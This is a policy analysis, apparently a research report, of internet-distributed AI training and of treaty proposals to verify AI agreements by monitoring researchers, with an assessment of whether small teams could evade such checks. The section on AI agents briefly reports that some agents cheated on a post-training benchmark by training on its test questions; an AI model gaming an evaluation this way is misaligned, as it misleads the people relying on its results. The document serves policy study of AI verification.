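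The startups built on at least three earlier lines of work. The oldest is federated averaging, which researchers at Google published in 2017. In this method, devices train separately on their own data and occasionally average their weights. DiLoCo follows the same pattern but uses a more elaborate outer step to combine the results.

A second line of work came from researchers who wanted volunteers to train models together. Ryabinin and others had published methods for this by 2020, and Prime Intellect adopted its technique for rounding updates to 8 bits from that work. The INTELLECT-1 team also concluded that communication software like Hivemind, an open-source library from the same researchers, would have worked better than the data-centre library it had used.

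The third is ordinary language-model training, and large companies and research groups had already published most of the methods for it. The table shows where the main parts of two of the runs came from.

| Part | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Combining updates | DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind | SparseLoCo, from Covenant AI and Montreal universities |
| Model design | Llama 3, from Meta | In the style of Llama 3 |
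| Splitting text into tokens | Llama 3's tokeniser | Gemma 3's tokeniser, from Google |
| Most of the pretraining text | FineWeb-Edu, from Hugging Face | DCLM, from a group of researchers |
| Dividing the model among a server's GPUs | FSDP2, part of the open-source PyTorch software | FSDP, the same general technique |
| Handling unreliable or dishonest peers | Prime Intellect's own software | Covenant AI's Gauntlet |

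Nous Research also started from open code. To test DeMo, Peng and colleagues took OLMo, a complete training program that other researchers had released, added their method and switched off the usual exchange of gradients. This let them compare DeMo with a published model without writing their own training program.

Most of what the teams had to build themselves was systems software to move data over bad connections and keep training running when machines fail. Prime Intellect's engineers wrote their own update-compression code, which ran more than 60 times faster than the standard PyTorch version. After the run, they decided that software designed for data centres was the wrong starting point and began a new communication library, which they released in May 2025.

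This work required rare skills, but a later team doesn't have to repeat all of it. Prime Intellect published the software, data and intermediate versions of INTELLECT-1, and Pluralis has published code for Agora. A new team would need fewer skilled people than the first teams did, but it would still need some who can adapt the software and notice when training goes wrong, as Covenant AI's staff did when their model stopped improving.

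Google's researchers evidently follow work from outside the large AI companies. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a Google paper, cites both Covenant-72B and DiLoCoX, though this doesn't prove that Google uses anything from either project.

The same companies often train models both over the internet and on ordinary clusters. Arcee AI, which supplied three of INTELLECT-1's authors, later built an open model with 400 billion parameters for about $20 million, and investors now value the company at more than $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*). It is also a Prime Intellect customer. People who can train a model over the internet can find well-paid work at companies that use ordinary clusters, which makes it harder for volunteer projects to keep them.

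### Companies, with amateurs at the edges

Each of the four core teams had a company behind it, and only two of the 36 authors, Kingma and Anthony, were listed without an employer or institution. Amateurs took part mainly by lending or renting hardware. Projects that volunteers run themselves, such as CrowdGPT, have so far been much smaller.

The papers identify employers much more reliably than workplaces, and a team with a common employer may not share an office. The Covenant-72B paper lists Covenant AI as the employer of six authors but gives no location for the company. Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) has a San Francisco dateline, which suggests that Prime Intellect is based there but doesn't show where its engineers work.

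Public records also overrepresent teams that want attention. Startups name their researchers to impress investors, customers and potential hires, and academics need publications. A team that wanted to stay hidden would publish no author list, announce no funding and thank no contributors. The four companies show that about a dozen skilled people can run a large training project over the internet, but they are a poor guide to how visible another team of that size would be.

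## Proposals to verify AI agreements by monitoring people

Inspectors enforcing a treaty could interview researchers, pay insiders to report forbidden work, and require companies to declare their staff, so they would not have to rely on what teams choose to publish. Policy researchers have proposed versions of most of these measures since 2024, mainly with governments and large AI companies in mind.

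Governments could check compliance with an AI agreement through six largely independent layers. Three concern hardware: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network connections between chips, and sensors that measure physical signs such as power use. The other three concern people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Engineers have yet to build and test many of the hardware devices. Governments already reward whistleblowers, interview witnesses and spy on each other, so they could introduce the layers that concern people at short notice.

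These layers work because large groups struggle to keep secrets. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini each credit between about 290 and 1,250 people, any of whom could report a violation or reveal one by accident. Accountants, builders and chip suppliers may also have relevant information. A small group of loyal people is harder to catch this way, and the core teams that trained models over the internet have had only about a dozen members each.

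### What a draft treaty would ask of researchers

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the full text of a possible treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI much smarter than humans as an extinction risk. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. All four public pretraining runs over the internet fall between those limits. Consilience would have exceeded the upper limit if Nous Research had finished training it.

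A limit on computing power would not be enough, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, by about threefold a year on the estimate the team uses. Article VIII of the draft therefore also restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and "distributed or decentralized training methods" that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. The last category could include work on successors to DiLoCo. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would still be allowed.

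Article IX deals with checking the research ban. Each country would have an agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalises violations and provides a secure way to report accidental discoveries. The treaty's technical body could also use three mechanisms:

- **Interviews.** American and Chinese officials would question people who used to work on restricted topics or who now work on adjacent ones. The researcher's home country could observe, to prevent misconduct.
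- **Employment monitoring.** Officials would keep track of where the same people work. A specialist who left a known job and had no visible new one might prompt further questions.
- **Resident auditors.** The United States and China would place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories.

Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for employment monitoring. It was founded in 1994 to give former Soviet nuclear scientists a reason to stay in civilian research, so it is better evidence for incentives than for surveillance.

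The workload depends on whom the agencies decide to monitor. According to the draft's notes, the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Agencies could plausibly interview 5,000 people, but those 5,000 would probably not include the staff of Covenant AI or Pluralis. A list of everyone with similar skills would be much harder to manage.

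### Why the chips alone would not reveal the research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) later catalogued 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban. It cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity to develop. The draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so they could continue much of this research without breaking the chip rules. Testing ideas at a larger scale takes more hardware and is easier to notice.

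Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with hidden data centres. An established company, such as OpenAI, DeepSeek or Prime Intellect, might also break the rules, although such companies generally obey the law and inspectors know where to find them. Academics or researchers with few resources might continue their work for ideological reasons. Inspectors can agree on monitoring procedures with a known company, but before they can monitor a secret project, they have to discover that it exists.

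The ban itself would discourage most people. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier research would reduce total effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Even if it is right, the people who continued would probably be the most careful about hiding.

### Monitoring through workplaces and employers

Site-based monitoring starts from an address, while employer-based monitoring starts from an organisation and covers its staff wherever they work.

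*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes inspections of AI developers. Inspectors might review code, documents and records of training runs, and interview key staff about security concerns. They could find out whether a developer was using unauthorised algorithms or had skipped required safety tests. But a developer could hide its code, or move the forbidden work to an organisation that had never registered as an AI developer.

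The table sets out the main steps. Some are explicit proposals for AI, while others extend practices from arms control or from government secrecy.

| Step | Whom it covers | What it could reveal | What it assumes | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared staff lists (employer) | Staff of organisations close to restricted research | Missing people, or jobs that don't match skills | The organisation comes forward and lists everyone | Inferred from arms-control declarations |
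| Interviews (site or employer) | Current and former researchers, and officials | Contradictions, hidden projects | Witnesses know something and can speak freely | Proposed by Scher and colleagues and Wasil and colleagues |
| Employment and hiring records (employer) | Researchers in or near restricted fields | Unexplained departures, recruitment for a hidden project | An employer hires people and keeps records | Employment monitoring proposed by Scher and colleagues; routine access to hiring files inferred |
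| Travel records (site or employer) | Named researchers | Repeated visits to an undeclared site | The team has to meet | Inferred from wartime limits on scientists' travel |
| Resident auditors (site) | Staff of selected organisations | Forbidden work at a known site | The work happens where the auditors are | Proposed by Scher and colleagues |
| Secured workplaces and entry logs (site) | High-risk researchers | Attempts to avoid monitoring | Researchers do the work at the office | Proposed by Scher |
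| Protected reporting (site or employer) | Anyone with inside knowledge | The existence of a secret project | An insider is willing and able to report it | Proposed by Scher and Wasil and colleagues |

A staff list would go only a little further than existing proposals. Scher expects a treaty to require high-risk organisations and individuals to declare themselves, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare relevant activities and show inspectors their records. Inspectors could compare the names on a list with publications and social media, test whether people know what their jobs require, and check whether the number of staff is plausible. These checks would expose an impostor more easily than they would find someone missing from both the list and public records.

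Using travel records for verification has a weaker basis. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, mentions travel and contact limits among the controls a government can place on its own staff, as the United States did during the Manhattan Project. Giving another country a record of where those staff travel is a much larger step. The report warns that even the home or work address of someone in an important role might be a national secret.

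Inspectors would also need access to undeclared sites. Scher proposes international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge accepted by the host country. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No country has used that power, so there is little evidence of how it would work against an uncooperative government.

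As a cheaper measure, Scher suggests requiring at least five employees from different divisions of an organisation to regularly sign a statement that it is doing no restricted research and plans none. American law already has a similar requirement for chief executives and finance chiefs, who must certify company accounts and face criminal penalties for lying. Having to sign would give honest employees a reason to ask questions, but Scher expects the measure to fail against a highly competent adversary.

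### How a whistleblower programme pays and protects

The usual model is the whistleblower programme that Congress created in 2010 at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. An insider who gives the SEC original information about a violation receives between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, if the information leads to a large enough penalty. Wasil and colleagues give the example of three people who revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The bank settled for $415 million, and the three received $83 million, or 20%. According to Scher, the programme has paid out more than $2 billion.

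In the United States, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act would apply the same model to illegal exports, including smuggled AI chips. IAPS's *Issue Brief* explains that penalties on violators would fund the rewards, so the programme might cost taxpayers nothing. PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* summarises the House version:

- The information must lead to a collected fine of more than $1 million. A $5 million fine would thus earn an informant between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and people who report together would share the award.
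- Foreign citizens can claim awards, which matters because many people who know about smuggling live outside the United States.
- An employee whose company retaliates can sue it.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). It changed the text first (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*), so the final terms may differ from the House version. The bill was still pending in the House on 11 June (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026). It will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

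Even if it passes, the law would reward reports about exports, not about forbidden research or training. It could help inspectors find hidden chips, but an engineer who knew of an illegal training run on legally purchased hardware could not claim a reward for reporting it.

#### Adapting the model to a treaty

The SEC can pay large rewards because banks have large assets and American courts can make them pay fines. A government that secretly broke a treaty would be unlikely to pay a fine, and a small group of researchers might have no assets to seize. Treaty members would therefore probably have to set up a reward fund in advance.

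Informants would also need stronger protection, since they might be reporting on their own government. Scher suggests offering them and their families asylum. Getting a message out could also be difficult, because a state can monitor its scientists, bug their computers or block their messages.

One proposal is for every relevant employee to regularly visit a building controlled by the inspectors, always for the same length of time, so that nobody attracts suspicion by going there or staying late. Inspectors could show each employee the parts of the employer's declarations that concern that employee's work. Someone who had never heard of a secret project might still notice that the declared number of chips or the description of a training run was wrong.

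Harack and colleagues discuss an extreme version in which each visitor passes on only a yes or no, and a system pools the answers before either side sees them. If 40 people visited and one answered yes, the inspectors would know to investigate, but neither they nor the employer would learn who had said yes. The employer's other secrets would be safe, but the inspectors would need some other way to find out what had happened, because the answer would contain no details.

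Large rewards also give people a reason to invent violations. Paying only after inspectors independently confirm a report would reduce that problem, though a genuine informant might then wait years for the money.

### Coached, loyal and frightened witnesses

Harack and colleagues doubt that any of this would work against a determined government. Such a government could keep people who knew about a violation away from interviews, choose staff for their loyalty, or threaten their families. Even a perfectly anonymous channel would fail if employees believed the government could identify them or would punish the whole group. Inspectors could not rule out such threats, because documents cannot prove that nobody made them.

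They conclude that interviews can provide fairly high certainty when little is at stake, and that whistleblowing can help in open settings such as academic research in free societies. They do not count on whistleblowers to expose military work or secret government projects. Scher is more hopeful, ranking whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the best ways to detect covert projects. Both views can be true, because the best available method may still be unreliable. A secret company project in a free country would also be much easier to expose than a secret state project.

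The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher would use the results only as one more reason to investigate. Better lie detection would make interviews more useful, but governments could also use it against dissidents.

Supporters of personnel checks reply that no single method has to be perfect. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a violator has a 20% chance of evading one method and a 5% chance of evading another. If the two methods are independent, the chance of evading both is 1% (0.20 × 0.05).

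This works only if the two methods fail for different reasons. If a government frightens its scientists into silence, both interviews and whistleblowing fail. With the same figures, the chance of evading both could then be as high as 5%, the same as for the stronger method alone. Combining interviews with chip monitoring should therefore help more than combining them with another method that relies on the same witnesses.

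Automation could weaken all the personnel layers. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. If so, fewer people would know about a secret project. Some people would probably still have to direct the work or maintain the hardware, but a project that needs hundreds of researchers today might need only a few trusted managers.

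### Privacy, abuse and borders

Interviews about AI research could expose commercial or military secrets as well as treaty violations, and a state that expected this would refuse to sign. Inspectors could limit interviews to questions agreed in advance. Scher also suggests that software could review a company's code and report only possible violations, so that no foreign official had to read the code. Using AI to monitor the researchers themselves would be riskier. Harack and colleagues point out that a system with access to everything key staff did would be an extraordinarily valuable target for spies.

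Governments could also misuse these powers at home. A register of researchers' jobs, contacts and movements would help an authoritarian state control its scientists, and an official could silence a critic by accusing them of forbidden research. Scher acknowledges that some of the 28 mechanisms could serve political repression or suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower programmes carry the least risk because they don't require constant surveillance.

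Scher and colleagues reply that several countries could share control of the monitoring and the treaty could define the authorities' powers narrowly. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave between one and ten people with unrivalled power. Only readers who already think superintelligence is a serious prospect will find that argument persuasive. It also doesn't show that the safeguards would work in a country with weak courts, where the authorities would be most tempted to misuse a register.

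National borders also complicate monitoring, because a company in one country can hire an engineer in a second who operates chips in a third. The draft treaty bans members from funding, hosting, supervising or otherwise assisting prohibited research, so each of the three countries would have to stop the part on its own territory. But if the engineer lived in a country outside the treaty, inspectors would have no right to interview them there, and members would have to rely on intelligence gathering, sanctions and visa bans instead.

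Even with full membership, a government could show inspectors what a declared team is doing but could hardly prove that no other team exists. Harack and colleagues see this as the basic difficulty. They think monitoring all the relevant people is probably infeasible, and would rather track AI chips, which exist in limited numbers and come from a few factories. They reach this view while assuming that training across many sites works almost as well as training in one place, so inspectors would have to find and monitor small data centres as well as large ones.

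## Whether scattered small teams could escape such monitoring

A small team could escape monitoring through workplaces and employers only if five things were true of it at the same time:

1. Its members have the necessary skills and work outside the organisations that inspectors know about.
2. They can cooperate without sharing a workplace.
3. They can gather enough computing power.
4. The model they train is capable enough to matter.
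5. The whole project stays unnoticed.

There is fairly good evidence that skilled people can work together from different places. The argument that they could escape monitoring is weakest where it requires them to gather computing power secretly, because hardware was sought openly for all four public pretraining runs over the internet.

### Skilled people outside known employers

Only two of the 36 people who wrote the main papers in this field appeared without an employer or institution. But a core team needs only about a dozen people, and many more than that have relevant skills. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI, and guesses that 1% to 10% of frontier research would continue under a ban. If 1% of 10,000 researchers carried on, those 100 people could form eight teams of twelve. This calculation treats Scher's guess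 about the share of research that would continue as a share of researchers, and it assumes that the 100 could find one another.

A ban would increase the number of experts without a relevant employer, since companies would have to stop the research that many of their staff do now. The most prominent of these experts would be easy to follow. Andrej Karpathy, for example, was a founding employee of OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in March 2026, while he was working independently, his AI agents ran 700 experiments in two days. Companies' staff lists would not include him, but he is so well known that an inspector would hardly need them to know about him.

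Engineers who learned from published code and never worked for a leading company are harder to find. Their number should grow, because Prime Intellect and Pluralis have both released software from their runs. Scher also points out that the skills needed to advance the frontier are rare, but that is less reassuring here because repeating a published method takes less skill than inventing one.

### Cooperating without a shared workplace

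The INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B papers each had authors from several organisations, so these teams evidently did not need everyone in one office. The papers don't show how often people met, and nobody has documented a large run by people who had never met.

Each run also had a company that paid salaries, held the cloud accounts and made the final decisions. An informal group would need some other way to do these things. Covenant AI's dispute with Bittensor shows how quickly a project can lose its income when partners fall out, and a group working illegally could not take such a dispute to court.

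A team that works from home avoids most site-based monitoring, because resident auditors and entry logs are useful only at a workplace. But remote colleagues have to write down much of what they would otherwise say aloud. Scher notes that researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, which often leaves a paper trail that a search warrant could uncover. Intelligence agencies could also intercept the messages of people they already suspect.

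Scher also proposes sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project or as customers looking for chips. People who have never met in person would be especially vulnerable to this, because they have little basis for judging whether a new colleague is genuine. A group of old friends would be safer, but could recruit only people they already knew.

### Gathering the computing power

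The technical obstacles look surmountable. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a simulation study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that training spread over many small sites could exceed the compute limits in existing and proposed rules. The simulation extrapolates far beyond any published experiment, and Rahman acknowledges that its figures become very uncertain at the largest scales. It also assumes a well-resourced developer, so it is not evidence that a dozen people could obtain the hardware.

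The public runs suggest that scattered small teams could not escape such monitoring. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, puts Covenant-72B's hardware at perhaps 160 chips, whereas developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of thousands. Even a tenth of the low end of that range would be thousands of chips, and the four companies had trouble attracting or coordinating far fewer.

They also looked for those chips publicly, announcing their runs and inviting others to contribute. All four companies reported their progress, and their researchers published the methods under their own names. Publicity helped them obtain computing power by bringing in contributors, investors and customers.

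A forbidden run would be easy to find if it were permissionless, because an inspector with the right server could join like any other contributor. In Covenant-72B, every peer held the whole model and could read the other peers' updates, so an inspector who joined would have had strong evidence from the first day. Approving contributors in advance would make this harder, but it would also reduce the number of people who could help.

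A ban would discourage contributors too. Hugging Face and the cloud companies that supplied Nous Research are easy to trace and have lawyers to advise them, so they would probably refuse to support an illegal run. Some individuals might continue out of conviction, but most could not supply a data-centre server.

The public record can't include a run that remained secret, but it gives some idea of how much hardware an open appeal can attract when taking part is legal. A secret appeal for an illegal project should attract less.

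#### A rich sponsor instead of a crowd

A team with a wealthy sponsor would not have to recruit in public. A single donor gave the open project Marin enough computing power for a training run about five times the size of Covenant-72B's. Marin's organisers announced the gift, but they did not need publicity to get it.

This is the best answer to the conflict between computing power and secrecy, but it changes who is violating the treaty. Anyone who can pay for a frontier run is likely to be a large company, a very rich individual or a government. The core team might still be a dozen people in a dozen homes, but the project would depend on the sponsor's money and its chip suppliers. Inspectors could investigate the money and the suppliers without knowing any researcher's name.

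### Whether the model would matter

The draft treaty would ban pretraining above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, only about twice what Covenant AI used. A small team could therefore break the ban with a somewhat larger public run, even though the resulting model would be years behind today's best.

Under a treaty that worked, however, the frontier would stop moving, and a team four years behind could eventually reach it. The team's progress would probably slow too, because much of it has come from other people's chips, text and published methods, several of which the treaty would restrict.

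Improving an existing model would be quicker. The draft treaty sets a lower limit for fine-tuning, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, but useful fine-tuning can take much less. INTELLECT-3 uses 12 billion parameters per token, and its first fine-tuning phase drew on datasets of about 217 billion tokens. One pass through them would take 6 × 12 billion × 217 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about a sixth of the limit. Reinforcement learning would add to that. The result might be a more useful or more dangerous version of a published model, though someone else would have done the pretraining.

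A team could also matter by discovering a better method without training a large model. Scher expects academics and poorly funded researchers who defy a ban to make progress slowly or through a wholly new approach, "if at all". Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a team with few chips would often not know whether it had found anything important.

How much these possibilities matter depends on the treaty's purpose. A small team is a minor threat for now if the aim is to stop anyone from training a model far beyond today's best. But if the aim is to keep every model below a fixed level of capability, the threat grows as methods improve.

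### Experts and technicians as witnesses

Rahman argues that spreading hardware over many sites makes secrecy harder in one way, because people have to buy, install and repair equipment at every site, and any of them could report the project. A single data centre could in principle run with a small staff inside one secure building. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) makes the same point about technicians and concludes that nobody could guarantee that all of them would stay silent.

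The chance that someone reports a project depends strongly on the number of witnesses. If each of n witnesses independently has a probability p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI projects.

| People who could report | Each has a 0.1% chance of reporting | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 5% chance |
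|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1% | 11% | 46% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% | Almost 100% |

If each person had a 1% chance of reporting the project, twelve people would probably keep it secret and 500 almost certainly would not. But the twelve would be experts who understand exactly what they are training, while most of the 500 would be technicians who install and maintain machines and may have no idea what the machines are for. If this ignorance cut each technician's chance of reporting to 0.1%, the larger group would have a 61% chance of keeping the secret.

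Spreading the hardware across more sites requires more technicians but not more experts, because much the same software can coordinate ten sites or a thousand, and the people who write it can stay in one place. Interviews and staff declarations aimed at AI researchers therefore become no more effective when a project adds sites. The added technicians are potential witnesses, but to benefit from them, a treaty would have to offer rewards and protection to installers, electricians and equipment dealers, most of whom would never appear on a list of AI researchers.

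Rahman suggests a reward programme for reports of unauthorised training, modelled on the bill that would reward reports of chip smuggling. The study rates the effectiveness of whistleblowing as high against private groups but low against states, because one country's programme can't easily reach insiders in another country's project. These ratings are Rahman's judgements, and no government has tested them on an illegal training run.

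The calculation fits states less well because it assumes that people decide independently, while a government can threaten all of them at once or choose only those it trusts. But Scher and colleagues point out that people inside a secret project may fear what they are building. They also warn that offering them money may look like paying citizens to betray their country.

Rahman's argument applies best to a developer that sets up its own sites. In the public runs, contributors maintained their own machines or rented them from companies that already had technicians. So a volunteer network would need few installers, but every volunteer would know about the run and could report it.

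### AI agents and the size of the core team

AI agents may reduce the number of experts a project needs. In 2026, several teams tested whether agents could do the work of AI researchers.

*PostTrainBench* (March 2026) gave each agent ten hours on one H100 to improve a small pretrained model. The best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained. Clark notes that some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions.

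By October, agents had matched a developer's own post-trained version of one such model. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 a pretrained 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series. The agents chose the data, wrote the training programs and decided which experiments to run, without research advice from people. After 104 hours, the model averaged 67.3 on six tests, compared with 66.5 for Alibaba's post-trained version. On a separate set of tests that the agents did not know about, it scored 48.2, compared with 47.9 for Alibaba's version. The project cost about $12,000.

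Better agents account for only part of the improvement since March. The four agents had 32 GPUs, so they could use about 3,300 GPU-hours instead of ten. They also had tools that ran jobs and stored results. Eight people wrote the paper on this system, and a human operator, or an agent acting for the operator, had to recover lost machines. But the system is open, so another team would not have to rebuild it.

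The agents mostly recombined known methods. Within the first hour, all four were building on the same public collection of reasoning examples, and they tested few alternatives. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a similar pattern in a contest to train a tiny language model in as few steps as possible. In 153 runs with 18 different AI models, the best agent cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method. This limitation may matter little to a small team that wants to repeat published work, since that takes little originality.

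Agents have also done large amounts of ordinary engineering. Prime Intellect's *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 agents rewrote one of the company's programs in two weeks. People set priorities and prepared automatic checks that compared the new program with the old one. This is relevant because systems software was most of what the internet-distributed teams had to build themselves. But the agents had a working program to copy, whereas a team training over unreliable connections has to find out why something new has gone wrong.

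No published experiment shows agents managing a large pretraining run on other people's machines. An agent could probably notice when a model stops improving and suggest a remedy, as Covenant AI's staff did, but a mistake at that scale could waste weeks of borrowed computing time.

In one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, the savings are much greater, and companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Even a tenfold gain would reduce a core team of twelve to one or two people. A team that small would have no staff list to declare and hardly anyone inside who could report it. The Decoder also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so teams may not shrink as much as the savings on writing code alone would suggest.

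AI agents can replace some experts, but they can't yet visit a site to install a server, and they need their own chips to run on. Scher concludes that once AI systems are good enough at AI research, a violator will need only computing power. Checks on researchers would then reveal less, and inspectors would depend more on tracking chips and checking requests to AI models for forbidden research. Checks at the leading AI companies would not be enough, because models that anyone can download can also do some AI research. In Prime Intellect's contest, the best run by one such model, Kimi K3, closed about half the gap to the human record.

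### Why expert opinions differ

Policy writers disagree about the danger partly because they have different violators in mind. Dean Ball, a critic of rules based on training compute, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that developers could make their work "less legible to the state" by dividing it among data centres. Ball was worried about people with a reason to hide rather than the leading companies, and thought that training on millions of home computers was unlikely. Ball also warned that strict controls would create more such people and drive AI development "into the dark".

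Transformer mainly considered the leading companies and was less worried. It cited the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who called the fears overstated because only about a dozen companies owned enough computing power for a frontier model, however many buildings they spread it over. Cloud companies also know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. The article added that reinforcement learning might weaken this argument because it needs less communication between sites.

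Kryś and colleagues partly agree with both views. They expect decentralised training to be harder to detect and shut down, because a fully decentralised network would have no obvious person or company for a government to hold responsible. But they also expect large companies to stay ahead, and think export controls on chips will remain useful. They say governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay far behind and defences improve.

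Epoch AI doubts that internet-distributed projects will gather as much computing power as frontier training uses this decade. It also warns that such projects limit which models a government can regulate if enforcement depends on finding large data centres. Both can be true because a model can be too small to compete with the frontier and still exceed a legal limit.

MIRI is the most worried about what scattered hardware could do, but also the most confident that inspectors could find it. After studying the problem, it tightened its draft treaty's rule on which groups of chips owners must register. In its blog post, MIRI wrote that a large scattered operation was "highly unlikely" to stay secret under the revised treaty. Rahman's later paper is more cautious and says that no single measure would defeat a determined state. MIRI wants governments to adopt its treaty, so it has reason to take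 the loophole seriously and to believe the treaty can close it.

Ball and MIRI disagree most about incentives. Ball expects strict rules to push developers into hiding, while MIRI expects penalties, along with rewards for informants, to deter them from hiding. Past internet-distributed training runs can't settle this, because nobody has yet had a legal reason to hide one.

### Three kinds of project

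The table compares a public collective, a private company whose staff work from home, and a state programme with hardware at many sites. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far and on the assumption that a treaty has banned the work.

| | Public collective | Private remote company | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Volunteers and staff of small companies | A few employees or contractors | People the government selects |
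| Computing power | Whatever an open appeal attracts | Whatever its investors can buy or rent | Paid for by the state |
| Site-based monitoring | Finds little, because there is no workplace | Finds little, because staff work from home | Works only if the state gives access |
| Employer-based monitoring | Misses unpaid volunteers | Works well if inspectors know of the company | The state controls the records |
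| Most likely source of exposure | Its own publicity | Staff, investors, suppliers or payments | Foreign intelligence or a defector |
| Chance of reaching the frontier | Very low | Low without an extremely rich sponsor | Highest of the three |

**A public collective** could escape both kinds of personnel monitoring and still be the easiest project to find. Scher expects some people who defy a ban for ideological reasons would publish their findings or organise events. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and an AI inspectorate could search it for signs of banned AI work. A collective that stopped publishing would be harder to find, but it would lose the publicity that brings in hardware.

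The choice between monitoring workplaces and monitoring employers matters most for **a private remote company**. Inspectors who visited offices might find nothing, while those who checked declared employers would have a list of the staff, wherever they lived. A company that didn't declare itself would still have to pay people and obtain chips, and Scher suggests using financial intelligence to look for hiring and chip rentals. A company of two or three people with many AI agents would leave few signs of hiring, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on tracking its chips. They might well miss it if it only ran small experiments or improved a published model, since that takes little hardware. It could not train a frontier model without buying or renting far more chips.

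**A state programme** could have both computing power and secrecy, because a government can pay for hardware without a public appeal and punish people who talk. States could also find the technical knowledge. Researchers at China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, helped develop the training method DiLoCoX, according to Import AI. They published the method, so their work is evidence of skill and not of a secret programme.

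Whistleblowers and interviews would be least reliable against such a programme. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that intelligence agencies can work without the suspected state's cooperation, and that countries with weak agencies could rely on those with stronger ones. But a state would have little reason to scatter its researchers. It could keep them all in one guarded building and spread out only the hardware, so inspectors looking for people working from home or at small companies would miss them.
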